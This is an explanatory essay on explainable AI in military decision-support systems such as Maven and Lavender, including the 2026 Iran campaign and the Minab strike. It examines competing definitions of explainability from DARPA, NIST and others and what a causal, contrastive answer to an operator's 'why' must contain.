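# Explainable AI in military decision support: what an explanation must supply and how its effect on operators can be measured

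## What do military decision-support systems do, and who asks them "why"?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, classification or ranking and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such systems to pick out objects in aerial images, rank targets, plan routes, allocate supplies and decide which of the wounded to treat first. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, whether an analyst, crew member or commander. Many recent systems contain machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Even the engineers often cannot tell why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to explain these outputs to people.

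Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how army cadets use machine advice, adopt a definition of decision-support systems in which a human expert can accept or reject the algorithm's suggestions. The ability to reject them distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has activated them. Most of the legal and ethical debate has concerned autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, consider this focus a mistake. They argue that militaries now use decision support to identify, select and nominate targets, which may leave little for the human to decide, even though people tend to regard it as harmless because a human still makes the decision.

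### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Suppose a drone photographs a yard on the edge of a town, where a long vehicle is parked beside a warehouse. This example is invented, but its steps follow those that officials and reporters describe for real systems.

The drone sends its images to an object-recognition model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of military and civilian vehicles. For each object it detects, the model computes a score for every label on its list. This vehicle scores 0.87 for "missile launcher", 0.09 for "crane truck" and 0.04 for all other labels combined. The system flags it as a missile launcher because that label has the highest score. Someone has to check against real cases whether flags with a score of 0.87 are right 87% of the time. Other software then places the flag on a map with other information the military has collected about the area, such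 as a burst of radio traffic a kilometre away and a week-old report of a launch from the same district.

The operator sees a box around the vehicle, the label, the score and the map. She has a few minutes to accept or reject the flag. If she accepts it and the vehicle is a civilian crane truck, a strike on the truck and anyone standing near it becomes more likely. If she rejects it and the vehicle is a launcher, the launcher may fire that night.

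Her acceptance does not launch a strike. In US practice, a target is nominated, reviewed by legal advisers and approved, usually by a three-star commander, as a former senior defence official explained in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The same steps apply whether a person or a machine proposed it. Software can still do much of the work in between. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's description of a system that finds the friendly unit best placed to strike, proposes munitions and angles of attack, and lets a commander choose among the options by clicking on a screen.

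### The systems in use

That system is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrower task of sorting drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, and it suggests and ranks targets. Klare reports that Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. After Anthropic refused to allow its model's use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the US government barred the company from military work and turned to OpenAI and others.

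The military values these systems because they save time and manpower. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the invasion of Iraq. Brian Hudson notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, a status that secures long-term funding. The push for speed has continued with another tool, which Tucker (2026) reported on in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

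Israel's military, the IDF, has used two systems in Gaza that drew wide attention, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. The IDF describes both in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026). It says the Gospel combines data from separate sources and points analysts to buildings and other physical objects that may have a military use, while Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups. Press accounts of Lavender differ sharply from the IDF's. Ukraine's systems are less disputed, but there is also less detail about them. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as tools that pool battlefield sensor data, let soldiers query it and offer recommendations.

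### The 2026 war against Iran

The largest reported use of decision support so far came in the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 in thirty-eight days. Nobody seriously disputes that Maven was central to these strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said publicly that AI tools had reduced work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

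It is unclear how much those humans could check. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't reliably show how long anyone spent on each, because teams work in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. Defense One (2026) notes that US policy still requires humans to select every target, but argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress made a similar complaint in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control.

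The argument has centred on a girls' primary school in Minab, which a missile hit on the first day of the war. Counts of the dead run from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe it did, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The school had once belonged to the naval base next door, and satellite images show that a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

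AI's role is much less clear. Klare relays a preliminary military assessment that out-of-date maps still showed the building as part of the base, and that it went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, say instead that the compound was a "deliberate" target from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. They say the analysts missed the new walls and the public traces of a school, and that Maven's AI is used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November, and cites media reports of "an over-reliance on AI" among the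 causes. Until the findings appear, stale data is the best-supported cause, while over-reliance on AI remains an allegation based on unnamed officials.

The parked vehicle is the other kind of target. It is not on any list, it may drive off within the hour, and the case for striking it starts with a model's classification of it.

### The "20 seconds" dispute

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine (central passage reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender, an AI system, had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had made its choices. One source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make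 sure the target was a man.

The IDF rejected this in a reply to the Guardian, stating that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is "simply a database", and that analysts must examine each target independently. In its longer account, the IDF describes stricter requirements for the Gospel. The analyst must examine the basis and validity of a suggestion in light of its sources, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

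Fortune (2024) could not verify what the unnamed officers said. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, judge the claim that reviews took seconds "likely incorrect". They think the pattern of strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the IDF's account with the officers' and finds them partly compatible, since in both a machine takes a first look at the data and the open question is what analysts do next. The IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if people cut corners under pressure. The figure of 20 seconds is one person's estimate of their own habit, which is not enough to support a claim about the whole army, and a written procedure does not show how long reviews took. Timed records of the reviews would settle how long they took.

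Both sides consider a review proper if the analyst looked into the reasons behind the machine's suggestion.

### Who asks "why"

The operator asks "why" because she has to make a decision within a few minutes. She wants to know what about the parked vehicle on her screen led the system to label it "launcher" rather than "crane truck". She needs an explanation she can read and check against the image or another source in that time, because a longer one is useless to her even if it is more complete.

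A commander further up may never see the image. The IDF describes a process in which intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals add their assessments, and an operational commander weighs military, legal and humanitarian considerations before deciding. The commander also answers for the result, and so has questions about the staff's reasoning as well as the software's output. These include why the staff believe this is a launcher, how much of that belief rests on the model, and whether anyone looked for evidence against it.

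Testers work on the system before it reaches either of them, and they use a single flag mainly as an example of how the system behaves. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old and describe an earlier version of the system, but a tester who saw such a drop would need to know its cause. For instance, if the model had learned to recognise launchers by their sharp shadows, it would fail whenever the sky was overcast, and the developers would have to retrain it or the military would have to restrict its use.

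Investigators ask why after the event, when they have more time but worse access. An early example appears in The Washington Post's account of Minab, where a person familiar with the strike said there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". An investigator can answer that question only if someone kept records of what data the system held that day, how old the data was, what the screen displayed and who approved the target. Two weeks after the strike, it was still unclear who had approved it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks afterwards, because a military that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools help.

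The investigator's answer may also lie outside the model. If Albergotti's sources are right, the cause at Minab was a database entry that nobody had corrected. In that case, even a perfect account of how software ranked the site would have exposed the error only if it included the entry's age.

### What operators do with advice

*Reliance* is whether operators follow a system's advice or keep to their own judgement. It can differ from the trust they report. An operator who says on a questionnaire that she distrusts the system but then accepts nineteen of its twenty flags relies on it heavily.

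*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and how often the system is right in the situation at hand. If a system is right far more often in clear weather than in fog, a well-calibrated operator readily accepts its flags in clear weather but looks for other evidence in fog. An operator who accepts them equally often in both is badly calibrated, even if her overall acceptance rate equals the system's overall accuracy.

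*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Kahn and colleagues call these errors of commission and errors of omission. The operator makes an error of commission if she accepts the launcher flag although the image plainly shows a crane arm folded along the vehicle's roof. She makes an error of omission if she passes over a real launcher in the next yard because the system drew no box around it. Accepting a flag quickly is not in itself automation bias, since the flag may be right and the evidence for it obvious.

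*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite of automation bias. People reject a machine's advice when it is right, or trust it less than an equally good human source. An operator shows it if she dismisses a correct flag from the model but would have accepted the same call from a colleague with the same record. Kahn and colleagues see an example in the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Writers on military AI worry far more about automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume that operators will defer to machines and overlook the evidence that people in high-risk settings are reluctant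 to rely on them.

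## What does "explainable AI" mean, and why do the definitions disagree?

Definitions of explainable AI share the goal of helping people understand why a system produced an output, but they differ on what this requires. Some require a model that people can follow, some require a statement of reasons alongside the output, and some require that users end up understanding the system better. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, so a buyer learns little from the claim that a military system is "explainable" until the seller specifies a definition.

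AI systems were hard to explain before the term "explainable AI" existed. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, worked from written rules and could answer "why" by listing the rules it had applied. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes such traces as helpful but unsatisfactory, since they often gave people more than they wanted to know, or reasoning they could not follow. Neural networks don't provide even this kind of trace. A network that labels vehicles has no rule about launch tubes to list, only a very large set of numbers adjusted during training.

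### DARPA's programme and its six questions

The best-known definition comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say it aimed to build more explainable models while keeping performance high, and to use explanations to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems. Eleven teams worked on models and ways to present explanations, and another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology.

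The condition about performance addressed a concern that the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that has deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it does not plot measurements. DARPA funded three ways around the supposed trade-off: altering neural networks so that they learn features people recognise, training models whose structure people can read, and fitting a simpler model to the behaviour of one that nobody can read.

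In a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that users of current systems could not get answered. For the operator looking at the parked vehicle, they would mean roughly the following:

- "Why did you do that?" What about this vehicle led the system to label it a missile launcher?
- "Why not something else?" Why did "crane truck" score only 0.09?
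- "When do you succeed?" On which vehicles, and in what weather, are the labels usually right?
- "When do you fail?" Does the system mistake other long vehicles for launchers?
- "When can I trust you?" Should she accept a score of 0.87 on a foggy evening?
- "How do I correct an error?" If she knows that the vehicle is a crane truck, how does she stop the system from flagging it again tomorrow?

"Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single flag, and answering them takes some knowledge of what went on inside the model. A tester could answer the questions about success, failure and trust from a good table of past results, without knowing how the model works. DARPA called both kinds of information "explainable AI". Much of the later argument over whether operators need explanations is about whether a table of past results would be enough.

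### A model, a statement or an effect

The definitions in use fall into three groups, according to what they describe.

*Model definitions* treat explainability as a property of the model. A decision tree reaches its label through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vehicle has more than three axles and whether a long cylinder lies along its back. Anyone can follow a short tree by hand. DARPA's graph uses this kind of definition, ranking whole families of techniques without reference to any user. NATO's principle of "explainability and traceability" also describes the system. It requires that military AI "be appropriately understandable and transparent", as quoted by Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The quoted wording doesn't specify who has to understand the system, or how well.

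*Statement definitions* concern what the system tells people. The fullest comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. They then set out four principles:

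- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation Accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The Explanation principle is very easy to satisfy. Phillips and colleagues stress that it doesn't require the explanation to be correct, informative or intelligible, so a system that printed "flagged because of vehicle shape" beside every box would meet it. Explanation Accuracy is the most important principle. It corresponds to what many researchers call *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

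Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, which is whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its output, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Suppose the model labels a parked vehicle a launcher because of its sharp shadow, but the screen reads "launch tubes visible". If the vehicle is a launcher, the label is right but the explanation is false. If the vehicle is a crane truck and the screen reads "sharp shadow", the label is wrong but the explanation is accurate. The operator is better off in the second case because she can see that the label rests on a shadow, which proves very little.

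Faithfulness can also conflict with intelligibility. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some audiences, and that a short, clear one may leave out much of what the system did. They allow for simple explanations that omit detail but don't settle how much an explanation can omit before it misleads, which matters a great deal for an operator with only a few minutes.

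Knowledge Limits differs from the other requirements because it concerns when a system should withhold an answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that is shown an apple and should report that it found no bird. Similarly, a launcher detector trained only on summer images might decline to label vehicles in snow. Declining would help answer DARPA's question "When do you fail?" but would not explain any label the detector gave.

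*Effect definitions* are based on what happens to the user. DARPA's formal definition is partly of this kind. It describes systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and "convey an understanding" of how they will behave in future. A system meets the last condition only if someone gains that understanding. Gunning and Aha write that an explanation is effective only if it helps people, so researchers have to run experiments with human users, even though automatic measurement would be convenient. Their planned measures included the user's *mental model*, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and when it succeeds or fails.

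The National Academies committee also cares about mental models, but it divides transparency into two parts by time. It uses "transparency" to mean how understandable and predictable a system is to the person overseeing it. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability is retrospective and covers the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation.

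The committee believes that operators in fast-moving military situations will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for the next occasion, unless there is time to read one before deciding. It reports that some researchers disagree. They expect operators under pressure to be too overloaded even for the live display, and would leave the learning to training, briefings and debriefings. The operator with the parked vehicle has a few minutes, which is enough for a short explanation but not for a conversation about how the network works.

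The US defence principle of traceability, one of the AI Ethical Principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, is harder to classify because it covers both an effect on people and the quality of records. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, with methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent and auditable. It does not require a reason for any single output, and an engineer with the right documents might satisfy it even if the operator knew nothing about the system.

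| Definition | Mainly about | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, in Gunning and Aha | The effect on the user, through a better model and a statement of reasons | Compare users' decisions and predictions with and without explanations |
| NIST, in Phillips and colleagues | The statement | Check the stated reason against what the model did, and ask readers what they understood |
| National Academies | The statement, valued for its effect on the mental model | Ask operators to predict how the system will behave next time |
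| US traceability principle | Records and staff knowledge | Inspect the documents and question the staff |
| NATO principle, in Lieber Institute | The system | Decide first what "appropriately" means |

The definitions probably disagree largely because these bodies have different jobs. DARPA funds research and needed a goal that existing systems did not meet. NIST is a measurement institute, so it broke explanation into properties that someone might eventually measure. The National Academies committee was studying people who work alongside machines under time pressure. The Pentagon and NATO wanted principles to cover every use of AI in their organisations, which favours loose wording.

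### Interpretability, transparency and auditability

Writers often use these words as synonyms for explainability, though each is useful for something separate.

The term "interpretability" is best kept for models whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. "Explainability" is broader because it also covers a neural network that nobody can follow, if a second program generates explanations for it. The second program may get the network's reasons wrong, a risk that does not arise when the operator reads the tree itself.

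Transparency usually means access to information about a system. A contractor could hand over every number in the network and every training image, and the military would still not know why the network classified the vehicle as a launcher. However, the term "transparency" has no settled meaning. The National Academies committee treats explainability as a part of transparency, while Phillips and colleagues list explainability, interpretability and transparency as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

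Auditability means that somebody can later reconstruct what happened, as the investigators of the Minab strike had to. An explanation of a model's reasoning would not show them who approved the target. A system can also show the operator an excellent reason but keep no record of it, so an investigator cannot examine it later.

### Three versions of the parked-vehicle system

Imagine that three contractors each offer the military an "explainable" launcher detector.

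The first contractor sells a decision tree of twenty questions. The contractor's engineers can trace any label by hand, so the tree meets a model definition. But the operator's screen shows only the box, the label and the score, so she cannot tell why the vehicle was labelled a "launcher". The tree therefore fails a statement definition, and it probably does not improve her decisions.

The second vendor sells a neural network with a language program that writes explanations such as "launch tubes visible on the roof" beside the box. Nobody can follow how the network reaches its label, so it fails a model definition. The explanation satisfies NIST's Explanation and Meaningful principles, but it satisfies Explanation Accuracy only if the tubes led to the label. Even then, the product may fail an effect definition, because operators may find the explanations so convincing that they accept more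 wrong flags.

The third vendor sells a network whose screen shows that, in haze, flags with scores near 0.87 were right in 55 of 100 test cases. This track record gives no reason for the label, so it would not meet DARPA's definition, which requires a rationale. NIST's Explanation principle is loose enough that the record might count as "evidence". It may still help the operator more than either rival product if it prompts her to look for a second source on hazy days.

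These products need different tests. A reviewer can test the decision tree without an operator by taking the measurements from a new image and trying to work out the label by hand. A tester can check the written sentence by painting the tubes out of the image and running the network again. If the score for "missile launcher" stays close to 0.87, the sentence is probably false. The tester would then have to ask operators what they took the sentence to mean.

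To measure an explanation's effect on decisions, the evaluator needs operators, images of vehicles whose identity is known, and a comparison between operators who see the track record and those who do not. DARPA planned a stricter test. Its teams were to test their systems with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and also to test a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. The last comparison is needed because a contractor may have weakened the model to make it explainable. Operators may then do better with explanations than without them, but still worse than they would have done with the best unexplained model.

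The tests also differ in how much work they take. Reading a small decision tree might take an afternoon, while an experiment with trained operators takes months of planning. If a contract requires an "explainable" system without specifying a test, the seller has a reason to choose the one that takes the least work.

### Do official documents still require explainability?

The clearest US requirement concerns weapons. In January 2023 the Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to call for technology and data that relevant staff can inspect and audit, and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated version for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Scharre (2023) notes that this language was new and follows the AI Ethical Principles. He links it to the spread of deep learning since the original directive.

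Read literally, the clause requires personnel who can explain the technology but does not require the system to explain anything. A separate clause requires the operator's interface to be "readily understandable". The directive governs weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to an analyst may fall outside it.

Sullivan argued in August 2024 that most recent efforts had moved away from explainable AI as a founding principle, which worried him because commanders are expected under the law of war to have reasons for what they attack. He mainly cited two documents. NATO's 2024 revision of its AI strategy recommitted the alliance to its principles but set no goals for explainability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, asks for transparent and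 auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but mentions neither explainability nor interpretability.

Sullivan was only partly right at the time. NATO had kept its principle, though it had done little with it. The declaration is hard to see as a retreat, because its wording closely resembles the US traceability principle of 2020, which does not use the word "explainable" either. Sullivan also leaves out the clause that the Pentagon had added to its weapons directive the year before. His better point, about substance, is that good documentation of how a military built a model does not explain the model's outputs.

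His claim fits US policy in 2026 much better. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that mentions neither explainability nor traceability. The closest it comes is promising "interpretable results" from one project on deterrence. Under the heading "Responsible AI", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asks for objective models with no usage restrictions beyond those in law. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

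Three of Hegseth's orders could matter more than the missing word. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which would leave little time to repeat an experiment on operators for each one. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The ethical principles are department policy, so they could change.

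A presidential directive followed on 5 June. IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that the White House summarised its aims for fielded systems as "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. A system could have all three properties without explaining its outputs. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the directive also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a new governance policy.

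The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also puts the 2023 weapons clause in doubt, because it gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update or whether a new version would keep the word "explainable".

But no one appears to have repealed the older principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still describes Responsible AI, the programme for putting the ethical principles into practice, as the department's approach. The traceability principle therefore seems to remain in force, at least formally.

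Practice is less consistent. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. GAO cautions that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department. The survey ran in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps. The office meant to close them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

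## What must an answer to "why" contain?

Suppose an operator asks why the system labelled the parked vehicle a missile launcher. It may be true that the vehicle is long, that it has a cylinder on its back, that most launchers look like this, and that someone reported a launch in the district a week ago. Under the *causal-reasons standard*, an answer to "why" must name the factors that made the system produce this label and not another. If the cylinder made no difference to the label, "because of the cylinder" is a false answer, even though the vehicle has one.

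The standard follows a common view in philosophy, that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Tim Miller (2017) quotes David Lewis's statement of this view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA's programme by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), also lists accounts of explanation as logical deduction, as statistical inference and as something relative to the people involved. Miller reports that most researchers have given up the deductive and statistical accounts as theories of everyday explanation, which deals with why a particular thing happened. An operator who asks about one flag wants this everyday kind of explanation.

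### What can pass for a cause

A feature can correlate with the system's output without causing it. Suppose crews usually park launchers under camouflage netting, and nine in ten of the vehicles the system flags are under nets. If the model ignores netting, it would give a vehicle the same label without the net, so it is false to say that it chose the label "because of the netting". Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, warn that people can easily make this mistake because machine-built models consist mostly of correlations and distances, which a reader may take for causal relations.

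However, a feature that only correlates with *launchers* can still cause the *label*. If a model has learned to rely on a sharp shadow, for example, an answer that leaves out the shadow is wrong.

A description of the input can also be mistaken for an explanation. If a screen lists "long body, eight wheels, cylinder on roof", the operator learns what is in the image but not which of these features the model used. Baber and colleagues make this criticism of a display for financial traders, which shows the features that accompany an alert but gives the trader no way to question why they led to one. They add that with heat maps, which colour the supposedly important parts of an image, it can be hard to tell whether the system used the coloured parts.

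A justification written after the decision is harder to spot. In Miller's terms, a justification explains why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was reached. An analyst could see launch tubes in the image and write "launch tubes visible" under the box. This might be an excellent reason to accept the label, and a commander needs such reasons before approving a strike. The caption is false only if the screen presents it as the reason the system produced that label.

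Miller suggests that if an explanation is meant to win the user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than the true cause. This might do little harm in a program that recommends films, but it would be dangerous in targeting. The operator's job is to catch the flags that are wrong, and a persuasive explanation that doesn't give the true cause makes them harder to catch.

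### Two questions in one "why"

Operators tend to confuse questions about the software with questions about the world. "Why did the system label this a launcher?" is about the system's output, while "Why should I believe that this is a launcher?" is about the vehicle. Miller relates an example from the philosophers John and Susan Josephson that shows how such questions can differ. Someone draws a red ball from a bag that holds only red balls. The contents of the bag explain why a red ball came out, but not why the ball is red, which might be because somebody painted it.

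*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the same separation explicitly. The paper presents explanations for programs that learn by trial and error, and says they are meant to explain the program's behaviour, not evidence from its environment.

The causal-reasons standard applies to the question about the output. The main argument for it is that the operator cannot weigh the flag as evidence about the vehicle until she knows what caused the flag. Her map already shows last week's report of a launch in the district. If the system flagged the vehicle only because it is near a known launch site, and that site is known only from the same report, then the flag and the report are a single piece of evidence.

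In an invented example, one in ten vehicles of this type in the area is a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 9, and the report triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the operator thinks the flag came from the vehicle's appearance, and so treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she triples the odds again to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%, although her evidence supports only 25%. A false answer such as "because of its shape" would encourage this error.

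Knowing the true cause also helps her decide what to check. If the label depends on the location, she should ask how old the site's entry is, the kind of question that might have exposed the outdated record at Minab. Knowing the cause also helps her predict the system's behaviour. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to build a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. An operator who knows that location caused the flag can expect the flag to disappear when the vehicle drives away, and a bread van in the same yard to be flagged too.

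### Why this and not that?

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He considers their most important finding to be that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without stating the alternative. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* cites only what makes the difference between the two.

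*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), a follow-up, gives the example of a program that identifies a picture as a crow. The program could explain this by highlighting the beak, feathers, wings and feet. If the user wants to know why it is a crow and not a magpie, most of that is useless because magpies have all of these too. The answer should point out that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring. Similarly, an operator who wonders why a vehicle is a launcher and not a crane truck learns nothing from its length or its eight wheels if both kinds of vehicle share them. If she suspects an inflatable decoy, even the launch tubes don't help, since a good decoy has those as well. She would need evidence such as engine heat.

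Miller bases his account on the philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition". To explain why P happened and not Q, one cites a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event that would have belonged to the history of Q. In Miller's formal version, each contrastive cause is therefore a pair. Bees and flies in his toy insect classifier both have six legs and five eyes, so the contrastive causes of "bee rather than fly" are the two pairs of features that differ, (stinger, no stinger) and (four wings, two wings). Someone who had counted only the wings could still give a satisfactory answer.

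A foil, which is a different output, is easy to confuse with a *counterfactual*, which states what the output would have been if some input or factor had been different. For example, "if the vehicle had been parked elsewhere, the system would not have flagged it" is a counterfactual. A counterfactual that changes the output from "launcher" to the foil, "crane truck", shows what separates the two labels.

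Miller also identifies a kind of contrast in which both events occurred. A tester may ask why the system labelled this vehicle a crane truck on Monday but a launcher on Tuesday, or why a new version of the model gives a different label to the same photograph. The answer has to come from comparing the two runs. Such questions matter for systems that the supplier updates often, because an operator's experience with the old version may mislead her about the new one.

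Explanations are also selective. Miller describes a short story about a fatal car accident, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in their experiments. The story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people asked to explain the accident mention only a few of them. They prefer abnormal causes to normal ones. Most people would say the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the air, although the oxygen was also a cause. People also favour deliberate actions over accidents, and causes over statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. Similarly, an operator can't learn from a score of 0.87 why the system chose its label, though the score may help her decide what to do.

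These findings describe which explanations satisfy people, and those aren't always the ones that help them decide well. Miller himself says that people select causes in a biased way. An operator may prefer an answer about an odd-looking hatch to one about an ordinary parking place, even if the parking place caused the flag. Miller's account is a good guide to shortening a true answer, but it can't be used to check whether the answer is true.

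### Baber's minimal set

Baber and colleagues ask what an explanation must contain at the least, and arrive at two components. One is a *situation model*, the features of the situation that the explainer has attended to. The other is *relevance*, the rationale for choosing those features and not others. The rationale can take four forms:

- Features: one or two details matter by themselves, such as launch tubes.
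- Clusters: details matter because they tend to occur together, such as a long vehicle with two support trucks.
- Beliefs: there is a causal idea behind the choice, for example that crews return to sites they have used before.
- Policy: the situation calls for a certain action, for example that an analyst should review every large vehicle near a launch site.

An explanation succeeds when both sides agree on the features and why they matter. Either side can also dispute the features or their relevance. The operator might object that the heat comes from a generator behind the vehicle, which challenges the situation model. Or she might ask whether the system would still flag the vehicle if it were parked elsewhere, which challenges the relevance of location. Baber and colleagues argue that few current systems support this minimal set, and that researchers have paid the least attention to the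 ability to challenge an explanation.

Agreement about features can't be taken for granted. In one cited experiment on managing road traffic, users often failed to notice that the computer's advice concerned a different motorway ramp from the one they were dealing with. A military operator could make the same mistake by reading an explanation of one vehicle while looking at another.

The minimal set adds to Miller's account the important requirement that the operator be able to argue back. But the set does not guarantee faithfulness, because a system could display sensible features and a sensible belief about launch crews even if neither influenced the label. The causal-reasons standard must therefore be a further condition, and it needs a precise test of what counts as a cause.

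### A definition of "cause"

Removing a factor and checking whether the output changes is one way to test whether the factor was a cause, but the test fails when a backup would have produced the same output. Lawyers call it the but-for test, as in "but for the faulty brakes, the accident would not have happened." In a well-known example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it was the cause.

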